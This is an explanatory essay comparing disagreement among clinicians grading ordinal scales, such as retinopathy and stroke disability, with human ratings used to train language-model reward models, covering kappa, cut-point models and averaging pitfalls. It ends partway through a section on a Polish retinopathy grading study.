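# What clinical grading disagreement teaches about ordinal human ratings for reward models

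## Graded ratings in clinics and in reward model training

An ordinal scale is a set of ordered categories whose spacing is unknown. On the scale "mild, moderate, severe", for example, severe is worse than moderate, but the step from mild to moderate may not be the same size as the step from moderate to severe. Doctors use such scales to grade conditions that no instrument measures directly, and language model developers now use them to rate a model's answers. In both fields, two competent people often grade the same case differently. Medical researchers have studied this disagreement for decades, while developers have trained language models on graded ratings for only a few years.

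### Three clinical scales

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and is a leading cause of preventable vision loss in adults. Researchers have long graded it on a 14-level scale from a large trial, the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study. That scale is slow to use because the grader looks for 21 lesions in each of seven photographs of the eye, and a computer program then turns the findings into a level. In 2002, 14 people from 11 countries met in Sydney and agreed on a five-grade version for everyday clinics, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy severity scale (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022, *Classification of diabetic retinopathy*). It is now the most common system in clinical use. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) lists the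 signs that define each grade. Image datasets commonly number the grades from 0 to 4 (*Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*).

| Grade | Typical signs | Matching levels on the research scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no apparent retinopathy | No abnormality | 10 |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls) and nothing else | 20 |
| 2, moderate | More than microaneurysms, less than severe | 35, 43, 47 |
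| 3, severe | For example, more than twenty haemorrhages in every quadrant | 53 |
| 4, proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | 60 to 85 |

The last column doesn't support treating grades 0 to 4 as equal steps, because grade 2 covers three levels of the research scale and grade 1 covers only one. This doesn't establish the true distances between grades, though, since the research scale is itself ordinal.

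Clinical guidelines tie treatment and the interval before the next examination to the grade. Screening can reduce the five grades to a decision about whether to refer the patient. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, the referral threshold fell between mild and moderate. With that threshold, two graders who differed over mild and moderate would disagree about referral, but two who differed over moderate and severe would both refer the patient.

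Premature babies can develop a different disease, retinopathy of prematurity, in which blood vessels in the developing retina grow abnormally. It often clears up without treatment, but in a few infants it detaches the retina and causes blindness. One warning sign is "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye become unusually wide and twisted. Graders choose among three levels: normal, pre-plus and plus. According to *Classification of retinopathy of prematurity* (Agarwal and Jalali, 2018), a 2005 revision of the international rules added pre-plus for vessels that look worse than normal but don't meet the definition of plus. To diagnose plus, graders compare the eye with a standard photograph, and at least two quadrants must show the signs.

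Under the treatment rules that Agarwal and Jalali give, an eye with stage 3 disease in the middle zone of the retina needs immediate treatment if the grader says "plus" and only follow-up if not. A child can lose their sight if the grade is too low. Overgrading also carries a risk, because treatment now usually starts with an injection into the eye, and a specialist Taylor interviewed in *A New Field Guide to ROP* said that its long-term side effects remain unknown.

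The three levels have no natural boundaries between them. *International Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity, Third Edition* (2021) recognises a continuous spectrum from normal vessels to plus disease, and cites concern about subjectivity as one reason for revising the rules. *SmartPlus*, a paper on computer analysis of these images, attributes most of the variation among experts to differing cut-points, the levels of abnormality at which each expert moves from one grade to the next.

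The modified Rankin Scale, adapted from a 1957 scale, describes disability after a stroke. *Automatic prediction of stroke treatment outcomes* lists its seven levels. A patient at 0 has no symptoms, and one at 1 has symptoms but can carry out all usual activities. At 2 the patient has lost some activities but manages daily affairs alone, and at 3 the patient needs some help but walks unaided. A patient at 4 cannot walk unaided, a patient at 5 is bedridden, and 6 means death. The rater usually assigns the level 90 days after treatment, traditionally from an unstructured interview. Unlike an eye grader, who can look at the photograph again, a Rankin rater has to interpret a conversation.

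The scale is used mainly as an outcome measure in trials. Tvrda, Mavromati and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the properties of traditional and novel approaches*, call it the most commonly used functional measure in stroke research and name disagreement between raters as its limitation. Trials have often reduced it to two categories, typically counting scores of 0 to 2 as good outcomes and the rest as bad. Taylor-Rowan, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials*, object that this discards information. With that split, a patient who improves from 5 (bedridden) to 3 (walking) is still counted as a bad outcome. They link this practice to trials that may have missed a real treatment effect, and warn that inconsistent scoring adds to this risk.

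### From one rating to a trained language model

A reward model learns from human judgments to score any response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring responses.

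A rating can enter this pipeline as a score for a single response or as a comparison between two. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used single scores for NVIDIA's public dataset HelpSteer, described in *HELPSTEER*. They gathered about 10,000 prompts and generated four responses to each. Contractors rated each response on its own, giving separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team chose single ratings partly because they require fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Four responses need four ratings but make six pairs, and eight responses need eight ratings but make 28 pairs.

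The other form is preference strength, a graded rating of how much better one response is than another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, showed raters two responses and offered a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They left out zero, which would have meant a tie, to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look closely at small differences, though a rater could still declare both responses invalid. Short ordered scales of either form are usually called "Likert-style".

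Suppose a rater gives a response a 3. The simplest way to use the number is to train the reward model to predict it, with squared error as the penalty:

$$L = (r(x,y) - s)^2$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r(x,y)$ the model's score and $s$ the human rating. A prediction of 2.2 for a response rated 3 has a penalty of 0.8 squared, or 0.64. Training changes the model to reduce the average penalty over the dataset. If three raters give the same response 1, 3 and 4, the prediction with the smallest total penalty is their mean, about 2.67, which none of them chose. The method also gives the same penalty for confusing 0 with 1 as for confusing 3 with 4, so it treats the grades as evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

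For comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Under a Bradley-Terry model, if responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If A scores one point more than B, that probability is about 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. For a one-point gap, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them. A Bradley-Terry score therefore lacks the kind of fixed meaning that "3 out of 4" has.

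If two of three raters prefer A and each vote enters the data separately, the penalty in this formula is lowest when A's score is higher by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because that gap predicts a two-in-three chance that a rater prefers A. A small gap in scores may therefore mean that the responses were nearly equal or that the raters wanted different things, and the scores alone do not show which.

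The basic formula also cannot represent "slightly" or "much". Lambert notes that developers often collect graded preferences but reduce them to binary choices before training, the same simplification as splitting the Rankin scale into good and bad outcomes. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the usual attempts to retain preference strength add hand-designed terms to the Bradley-Terry loss without modeling how people arrive at such grades.

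In the last step, the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them without human review, so a quirk of the raters can spread. Several research groups have found that reward models come to favour long answers, and Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer partly to separate helpfulness from length.

### Who rates, and to what end

A clinical grade can determine what happens to one patient or form part of a trial's result. A single rating of a chatbot's answer determines nothing by itself, because it is one of thousands of training examples. Isolated mistakes therefore tend to average out, but a habit that many raters share does not.

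Clinics and reward model projects differ in their raters as much as in their purposes. Specialists grade infants' eyes, and four of them provided the reference diagnoses in *SmartPlus*. *Reliability of the modified Rankin Scale in clinical practice of stroke units* (Pożarowszczyk, Kurkowska-Jastrzębska and colleagues, 2023) reports that certified raters apply the scale in stroke trials. HelpSteer used about 200 contractors in the United States. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000, so many that any two of them seldom rated the same set of responses. These raters were generalists with no expertise in computer code, so the team removed prompts that contained it.

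The two fields share a small vocabulary for dealing with disagreement:

- Rater calibration is training, worked examples and feedback meant to make raters use a scale in the same way; HelpSteer's contractors took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.
- In arbitration, a further rater, usually more senior, decides the cases on which the first raters disagreed.
- In adjudication, the raters who disagreed review the case together until they agree.
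- The reference standard is the grade that researchers treat as correct when they evaluate raters or models.

The comparison between the fields is weakest on the reference standard. Researchers can check a grading scale for an eye disease against the disease's later course, which does not depend on what the grader wrote down. Yang and colleagues report that the 14-level retinopathy scale predicted progression over one, three and five years in 3,711 untreated eyes. Helpfulness has no comparable later course to check ratings against. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgments, made under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Some disagreement among chatbot raters may therefore not be error.

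### Human ratings in 2026

Developers no longer rely only on human ratings for this kind of training. In mathematics and programming, they can reward a model automatically when its answer matches a known solution or its code passes tests. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge checks one by one, and notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. AI judges can also supply preferences in place of humans. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of an AI judgment at less than a cent.

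Even so, Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for establishing the correct labels in evaluations. How the laboratories combine human and AI judgments is not public. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise and more bias. Clinical grading gives some reason to doubt that human data have little bias. If eye specialists each keep their own cut-points, then some of the apparent noise in a pool of raters comes from each rater's consistent habits, and methods that reduce random error may not correct for them.

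Clinical researchers have tried calibration, arbitration, adjudication, side-by-side comparison and statistical correction to deal with clinicians' disagreements about grades. Which of these helped, and would the same methods help people who grade a language model's answers?

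## What measurement theory says about disagreement on a graded scale

Whether any of these remedies can work depends on why the raters disagreed. Statisticians who study ratings usually start by assuming that each item has a latent quality, an unobserved continuous quantity such as the severity of a disease or the helpfulness of an answer. A rater perceives this quantity imperfectly and assigns a grade based on that perception. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and its predictions differ for different kinds of disagreement.

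### From latent quality to a grade

Suppose a rater sorts answers into grades 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is best. The rater then has two cut-points, one where grade 1 gives way to grade 2 and one where grade 2 gives way to grade 3. A rater with cut-points at 3.5 and 6.5 who never wavered would give every answer of quality 5 a grade of 2. Real raters do waver, so the model deals in probabilities:

$$P(Y_{ij} \le k) = F(c_{jk} - \theta_i)$$

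Here $Y_{ij}$ is the grade that rater $j$ gives to item $i$, $\theta_i$ is the item's quality, and $c_{jk}$ is rater $j$'s cut-point between grades $k$ and $k+1$. $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, often the logistic curve used in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of exactly 2 is the probability of "at most 2" minus the probability of "at most 1".

With the logistic curve, the rater described above (rater A) gives an answer of quality 5 a grade of 1 with probability 0.18, 2 with probability 0.64 and 3 with probability 0.18. Rater B, whose cut-points are 5.5 and 8.5, gives those grades with probabilities 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03. Both raters perceive the answer's quality equally well, but A's most likely grade is 2 and B's is 1.

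Each of B's cut-points lies two points above A's, so B consistently grades lower. Psychometricians call this rater severity. A rater can also set the lower cut-point very low and the upper one very high, which gives nearly everything the middle grade without making the rater harsh or generous on average.

Language model researchers already use versions of this formula. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to preference strength, replacing $\theta_i$ with the difference between two responses' scores and using one set of cut-points for all raters. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the grades of several AI judges, gives each judge its own cut-points and its own multiplier on quality. A judge with a multiplier near zero gives almost the same mix of grades to good and bad answers.

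### Three sources of disagreement

Random error, the wavering just described, can make one rater grade the same answer differently on Monday and Tuesday. Raters who perceive the same quality can also give different grades because their cut-points differ. Finally, raters may be judging different things, in which case no single $\theta_i$ describes what all of them see.

An example shows how the last case differs from the others. Answer X scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, while answer Y scores 5 and 7. A rater who weights accuracy at 80 percent and brevity at 20 percent gives X 7.0 and Y 5.4. A rater with the opposite weights gives X 4.0 and Y 6.6. Even if both raters use A's cut-points and make no errors, their grades put X and Y in opposite orders.

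The three sources therefore leave different traces:

| Source | Order of the items | The same rater grades again | The raters discuss the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Raters sometimes reverse items of similar quality, in no steady direction | The grade often changes | One rater notices a slip and corrects it |
| Different cut-points | Raters agree on the order, apart from ties | Each rater repeats the same grade | They describe the item alike but dispute the label, and can settle it by agreeing on a boundary |
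| Judging different things | Raters reverse the same pairs every time, even when the gap is large | Each rater repeats the same grade | They give different reasons, and agree only if one gives way or a rule says what counts |

These entries follow from the model and are not findings. The discussion column is the weakest because a junior rater may defer to a senior one whatever the cause of their disagreement. The rank-order column is the easiest to test, and researchers studying plus disease did so by having experts both grade images and compare them in pairs.

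If A graded the answer of quality 5 twice, without remembering the first time, the two grades would match 47 percent of the time. B's would match 51 percent of the time, but A's grade would match B's only 34 percent of the time. Two raters who shared A's cut-points would match each other 47 percent of the time, as often as A matches A. So when raters agree with themselves noticeably more than with each other, random error doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

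In one real set of ratings, two experts appear to have used different cut-points. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) uses 33 recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour, which experts classified as normal, suspicious or pathological. Two of the experts agreed on 23 recordings and differed by one grade on the other ten, with the second expert choosing the more worrying grade every time. If each expert had been equally likely to give the higher grade, all ten differences would fall in the same direction about once in 512 tries. Shared cut-points plus random error are therefore a poor explanation. The pattern doesn't prove that the cut-points differed, though, because the second expert may have been alert to some warning sign that the first ignored.

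Two complications affect ratings of chatbots in particular. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists annotator drift, in which labels change over time, among the common problems of preference data. A rater whose cut-points rise over several months will change grades on a second pass mostly in one direction, whereas random error would change them in both. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the usual training method's assumption that each person has a preference about a response and that the task captures it. It argues that some preferences are weak or form only during the task, and that some raters answer without having any preference. Answers given without a preference could easily pass for random error, but averaging many of them does not bring the estimate closer to a true value, because there is none.

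### Kappa on ten items

Agreement studies usually report kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce. To see what it measures, remove random error and let A and B grade ten answers whose qualities run from 1 to 10:

| Quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

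They give the same grade to six answers out of ten. Some matches would occur even if both raters ignored the answers and dealt out their usual grades at random. A uses the three grades for 30, 30 and 40 percent of answers, and B for 50, 30 and 20 percent. Random dealing would produce a match with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.32. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

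$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.32}{1 - 0.32} = 0.41$$

This version counts every mismatch equally. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps between grades more. Linear weights charge 1 for a gap of one grade and 2 for a gap of two, while quadratic weights charge 1 and 4. Weighted kappa is then one minus the average penalty observed, divided by the average penalty expected from random dealing:

| Weights | Observed penalty | Penalty expected by chance | Kappa |
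|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Linear | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Quadratic | 0.40 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

The observed penalty stays the same because A and B never differ by more than one grade. Kappa rises only because randomly shuffling their grades would produce some two-grade gaps, which the heavier weights penalize more.

The choice of weights can also change the conclusion about agreement in real ratings. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* (2026), patients and physical therapists rated the difficulty of various exercises on a five-grade scale. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights, which the paper calls moderate agreement, and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which it calls substantial. A kappa is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless its weights are reported. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* advises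 against using the same verbal labels for all weighting schemes.

A and B never contradict each other on order, though none of the three values shows this. Whenever one rater grades one answer above another, the other rater either ranks them the same way or gives them the same grade. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a separate measure for this kind of agreement. It compares raters' estimated evaluations, adjusted for each rater's habits, instead of the grades themselves.

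Whether a kappa of 0.41 is a problem depends on how the grade is used. If grade 3 means "treat", A treats four of these ten patients and B treats two. Whether the patients at 7 and 8 are treated then depends on which doctor they see, even though both doctors would rank them identically. A reward model mainly needs to learn which answers are better, so for that purpose a good part of the disagreement between A and B may be removable.

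### The same raters, different cases

Kappa also depends on which items the raters see, even when the way they grade stays the same. If we keep the four answers on which A and B differ (those of quality 4, 5, 7 and 8) but replace the other six with answers of quality 3 or below, the raters still agree on six out of ten. But A now gives grade 1 to 60 percent of the answers and B to 80 percent, which raises chance agreement to 0.52. Unweighted kappa falls from 0.41 to 0.17, and quadratic-weighted kappa falls from 0.73 to 0.58.

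*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with two vets who examined dogs' eyes to decide whether the animals were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split about evenly between passes and failures, kappa rose to 0.77.

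The same effect hides a real difference in agreement in English breast screening. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the mammograms of 401,682 women. Two readers had independently decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. They agreed on 93.6 percent of women at their first screening and on 97.2 percent at later ones, where earlier images were available for comparison. Kappa was 0.62 in both groups, because recalls were rarer at later screenings and this lowered kappa enough to offset the higher agreement. Quinn and colleagues conclude that ordinary kappa is unsuitable where the outcome is rare or where its frequency varies between the groups being compared.

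Kappa's dependence on case mix has a defence. Vanbelle and colleagues separate agreement, which is how close the raters' grades are, from reliability, which is how well the grades distinguish between patients in a given population despite error. Reliability should fall when the patients are all alike, since there is less to distinguish. The inventors of quadratic-weighted kappa meant it to summarise agreement, but it turned out to estimate reliability. On this view, kappa should vary with case mix, and the mistake is to carry a value from one population to another.

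Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, raises a more damaging objection to kappa by comparing different processes by which doctors might reach a yes-or-no diagnosis. In one, the doctors are certain about 80 percent of cases and guess on the rest. In another, each doctor has an 80 percent chance of being right about every case. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, kappa is 0.80 for the first process and 0.36 for the second. The second figure drops to 0.17 if only one patient in ten is sick. Uebersax warns that a researcher who relies on the usual verbal labels for kappa could reject a useful procedure. Many combinations of process and case mix also produce the same kappa, so a dataset's builders cannot use kappa alone to determine why raters disagreed or which remedy to choose.

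### Averaging the grades

Averaging is the most common way to deal with disagreement in training data, and it treats category numbers as quantities. Suppose four raters score one answer 0, 0, 4 and 4 for helpfulness, and four raters all give another answer a 2. Both answers have a mean of 2, so a reward model trained with squared error learns the same target for both, even though the raters disagreed sharply about the first answer and agreed that the second was middling.

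Even the claim that the two answers are equally good on average assumes that the grades are equally spaced. Suppose the five grades stand for qualities of 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. The lukewarm answer then averages 3 and the divisive one 2. If the grades instead stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the lukewarm answer averages 1 and the divisive one still averages 2. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the grades, so it provides no basis for choosing between these spacings.

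*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) reviewed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales. All of those that analysed ordinal data had treated the category numbers as quantities. The paper shows that doing so can produce differences that do not exist, miss differences that do, and even reverse the order of two groups. One of its figures shows that these errors arise because the average grade depends on the spread of the underlying quality as well as its mean.

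A model whose answers are better on average can receive a lower average grade. Suppose two language models each write many answers, which error-free raters grade from 0 to 4 with cut-points at qualities 1, 2, 3 and 4. The steady model's answers follow a bell curve with mean quality 4.0 and standard deviation 0.5. The erratic model's answers follow one with a higher mean, 4.5, but a standard deviation of 3. The steady model earns an average grade of 3.48 and the erratic model 2.93. An answer of quality 9 gets a 4, the same as an answer of quality 4.1, so the erratic model gets no extra credit for its best answers, while its weak answers still lower its average. Collecting more ratings would estimate these averages more precisely but would not correct the ranking. Liddell and Kruschke likewise found that averaging several ordinal measurements does not fix the problem, and they recommend the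 cut-point model with a normal curve as $F$.

Not every methodologist accepts this. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) defends using category numbers in factor analysis, a technique for finding common causes behind the answers to many questions. It argues that simulations favouring ordinal models assume that normally distributed quantities lie behind the grades, and that one could just as easily build a simulation on the opposite assumption, in which the ordinal model would fail. An ordinal model also infers distances between grades from how often people used each one, and the paper considers these distances as implausible as equal ones. It regards either treatment as defensible for scales with three to six categories, but says that researchers who prefer the more complicated scoring should show that it relates better to some outside criterion.

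This reply changes what the reversal proves, though the reversal remains. The erratic model is better only if an answer of quality 9 really is worth five points more than one of quality 4. A developer who cares more about avoiding terrible answers than getting brilliant ones might sensibly choose the steady model, which also has the better average grade. The dispute is over how much the numbers should be worth, which can't be settled from the grades alone.

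Sometimes two groups' ratings can be compared without settling how to number the categories. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, advise first checking whether one group's ratings are at least as high as the other's at every step of the scale. In their invented survey, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad. In one version, 30 percent of Marines answer "never" against 20 percent of students, 55 percent answer "rarely" or less against 40 percent, and so on up the scale. Students are then sadder on average under any numbering that rises with the categories. In the other version, 40 percent of Marines are never sad and 30 percent always are, against 5 and 20 percent of students. The usual numbering makes the students sadder on average, but anyone concerned about people who are always sad would find more of them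 among the Marines.

The check is easy to run and would help with reward data. The comparison between the steady and erratic models fails it, as does the comparison between ratings of 0, 0, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 2, 2. When a comparison passes, the spacing between grades affects how far apart the two items are but not which ranks higher. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the cut-points from the data during training.

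### What one rating per item leaves out

Suppose a project pays for one rating of each answer, and one answer gets a 1. The rater may have made a mistake, may grade severely, or may care about something that other raters do not, and the project can't tell which from that rating alone.

Adding more answers does not by itself solve the problem. If rater A grades one batch and rater B gives lower grades to another, B may be more severe or B's batch may be worse. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that a cut-point model can reproduce any two sets of grades exactly if its cut-points can vary freely for each group, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. If a project randomly splits thousands of answers between A and B, the two batches should be about equally good, and a lasting gap in average grade suggests that the raters differ. But the gap doesn't show whether one rater is more severe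 or is judging something else.

A second rating of the same item adds information that single ratings of any number of items cannot provide. Uebersax gives an example with doctors who make a positive diagnosis in 70 percent of sick patients. Every patient might have a 0.7 chance of being diagnosed, or half might have a 0.5 chance and half a 0.9 chance. With one doctor per patient, the diagnosis rate is 70 percent in both situations. With two, both doctors make the diagnosis in 49 percent of patients in the first situation and 53 percent in the second.

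That difference is small, and more raters make the pattern clearer. Uebersax imagined ten doctors diagnosing each of 100 patients and counted how many patients received each number of positive diagnoses, from zero to ten. Of five possible relationships between severity and diagnosis, one fitted those counts much better than the rest. The method assumes that all the doctors follow the same relationship, so it cannot detect differing cut-points without an extension.

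Who repeats the rating matters as much as how many ratings there are. When the same rater grades an item again and has forgotten the first grade, any change reflects random error or drift. When different raters grade the same items, their disagreements combine random error, different cut-points and different criteria. One rater always grading higher than another suggests different cut-points, but if they rank items in different orders and still do so when they grade again, they may be using different criteria. Separating all three sources requires both regrading by the same rater and grading by different raters.

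Estimating graders' severity does not require every item to be graded twice. Lange simulated a test in which five graders marked the essay answers of 10,000 students, with half the students graded twice and the rest once. Data from all the students was used to calibrate the questions and the steps of the scale, but only data from those graded twice contributed to the estimates of severity. Overlap can also be indirect. If grader A shares items with grader B, and B shares other items with grader C, a model can place A and C on one scale even though they never graded the same item. Errors add up along such a chain, which is a concern for a project like HelpSteer2, whose raters seldom overlapped.

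An even split of votes in pooled comparisons may likewise come from indifferent raters or from two firmly opposed groups. Asking each rater a second time would distinguish these cases, but identifying the mix of preferences in general is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators differ, finite data from pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the underlying mix, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

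### Checking grades against something outside them

Repeated and overlapping ratings show how raters differ, but not who is right. Two raters who make the same mistake still agree, so researchers need an external criterion to detect the mistake, meaning a fact about the case that does not depend on the grade.

In breast screening, later diagnoses provide a check on readers' decisions. Quinn and colleagues recorded whether each woman had cancer diagnosed at that screening, before the next one or at the next one. Of the 6,856 women with cancer, both readers had recalled 3,251, and they had disagreed about 680. In the remaining 2,925 cases, or 43 percent, both readers had decided that the woman needed no further tests. Agreement statistics count all of these as successes. Not all were necessarily errors, because some of the tumours found at the next screening may have been invisible or absent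 the first time, but researchers need the later diagnoses to investigate how many were.

According to *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989), agreement data alone can yield either a direct estimate of raters' accuracy or only an upper bound on it, depending on how the raters reach their decisions. Raters grading a continuous quality may share misconceptions, so it seems safer to assume that their agreement gives only an upper bound.

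Many clinical scales lack the kind of outcome check that the 14-level retinopathy scale passed. For plus disease, the reference standard in *SmartPlus* was the majority grade of four experts, who met to settle the images they were split on. Linear-weighted kappa was 0.42 to 0.63 between pairs of experts and 0.61 to 0.80 between each expert and the reference standard. Every expert had helped to set the standard, so higher agreement with it was expected and doesn't show that the standard was correct. Where a true criterion is unavailable, Uebersax's earlier paper suggests comparing routine diagnoses with those of an expert panel that has much fuller information about each case than the ordinary raters had.

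Some of what raters call helpfulness is factual correctness, and the medical model carries over well to that part. A checker can look up a date, rerun a calculation or execute a piece of code, and the result does not depend on what the rater preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. If nine out of ten raters give such an answer a 4 and the tenth scores it lower, the tenth is right, and the disagreement is useful evidence of an error.

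Other parts of helpfulness are matters of taste. The same textbook describes a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical setting but annoys people in casual conversation. No independent test, like a biopsy in medicine, can settle these disagreements. A developer can set a rule, such as keeping answers to simple questions short, and check whether raters follow it, but this doesn't establish that users want short answers. Without a rule, repeat ratings can show whether a rater's taste is stable, and a broad sample of raters can show how common it is. If half of them consistently want detail and the other half brevity, an arbitrator who declares one side correct is choosing which users to please.

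Most ratings of helpfulness mix factual accuracy with matters of preference. A grade of 2 out of 4 might mean that the answer contained a mistake, that it was too long, or both, and an external check can settle only whether it contained a mistake. HelpSteer has separate grades for correctness and verbosity, so a fact-checker can test the correctness grades without deciding how long a good answer should be.

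## Studies that measure how far raters agree

The simplest way to study disagreement is to have several people rate the same items as they normally would, then compare their ratings. Such a study can show how much the raters disagree and at which grades. If they rate some items again later, it can also show how consistent each rater is. It cannot show which remedy works, because it doesn't change how the raters work.

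### Plus disease in three countries

The Benefits of Oxygen Saturation Targeting (BOOST) II trials compared oxygen levels for very premature babies in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The babies in the three countries were similar, and all the eye doctors were told to apply the same rule when deciding whether to treat retinopathy of prematurity. But British doctors treated 19.2 percent of the babies, compared with 7.7 percent in Australia and 7.5 percent in New Zealand.

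Fleck, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance*, checked whether the doctors graded the disease differently. They recruited seven ophthalmologists from the British trial, eleven from the Australian and New Zealand trials, and six experienced specialists from outside the trials to serve as the reference. All 24 graded photographs from 42 eye examinations, with no clinical information and no standard photographs for comparison. On average, each reader sorted the 42 examinations like this:

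| Readers | Normal | Pre-plus | Plus | Would treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.1 | 15.3 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 19.6 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Outside specialists | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 12.8 |

The national groups differed at both boundaries. British readers rated an average of 29.4 examinations above normal, including 14.1 as plus, while readers from Australia and New Zealand averaged 22.1 and 8.5. Lower cut-points among the British readers would produce this pattern, and Fleck and colleagues also conclude that the British had a lower threshold. With only 18 readers, the evidence is moderate. Differences this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time for plus disease and 4% of the time for treatment.

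Nationality explains only part of the spread. Among the British readers, the number of plus diagnoses had a standard deviation of 6.2, which is more than the gap between the two national averages. Across all 24 readers, Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters and counts every mismatch equally, was 0.30 for plus disease and 0.35 for the decision to treat. The outside specialists, whose grades were supposed to be the standard, agreed with each other least, with kappas of 0.18 and 0.19.

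The readers were far more consistent with themselves than with each other. Six examinations appeared twice in each reader's set, and weighted kappa between the first and second grades was 0.85 for plus disease and 0.88 for treatment. By the reasoning in the previous section, such a gap points to lasting differences between readers rather than inconsistency within each reader. The gap looks larger than it is, though, because weighted kappa is usually higher than unweighted kappa, and because readers may have recognised the repeated eyes among the 48 examinations.

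The babies' later eyesight is a rough outside check. At two years, 3.2 percent of the British children had severe visual impairment, against 0.55 percent in Australia and 0.29 percent in New Zealand, so the lower treatment rate in those two countries did not leave more children with severe impairment. This doesn't prove that the British doctors overtreated. In the subgroup of British children for whom the trial gave causes, most of the severe impairment was caused by problems in the brain, and retinal detachment accounted for only four cases among 551 children, which is too few to settle where the cut-point for plus disease should be.

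### Diabetic eyes with no grading training

Poland has no trained graders for diabetic retinopathy because it has never had a national screening programme. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022) had three Polish retina specialists grade both eyes of 335 screening patients on the five-grade international scale. The team first removed patients whose photographs any grader judged too poor to use, which probably raised agreement.

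All three specialists agreed on 56 percent of the 1,501 images, two of the three agreed on 39 percent, and each gave a different grade to the remaining 5 percent. These totals hide where the agreement lies. The specialists gave one grade to each eye, and in 641 eyes at least two of them gave the same one:

| Majority grade | All three agreed | Two agreed | Share unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no retinopathy | 361 | 149 | 71% |
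| 1, mild | 20 | 62 | 24% |
| 2, moderate | 3 | 37 | 8% |
| 3, severe | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 4, proliferative | 0 | 3 | 0% |

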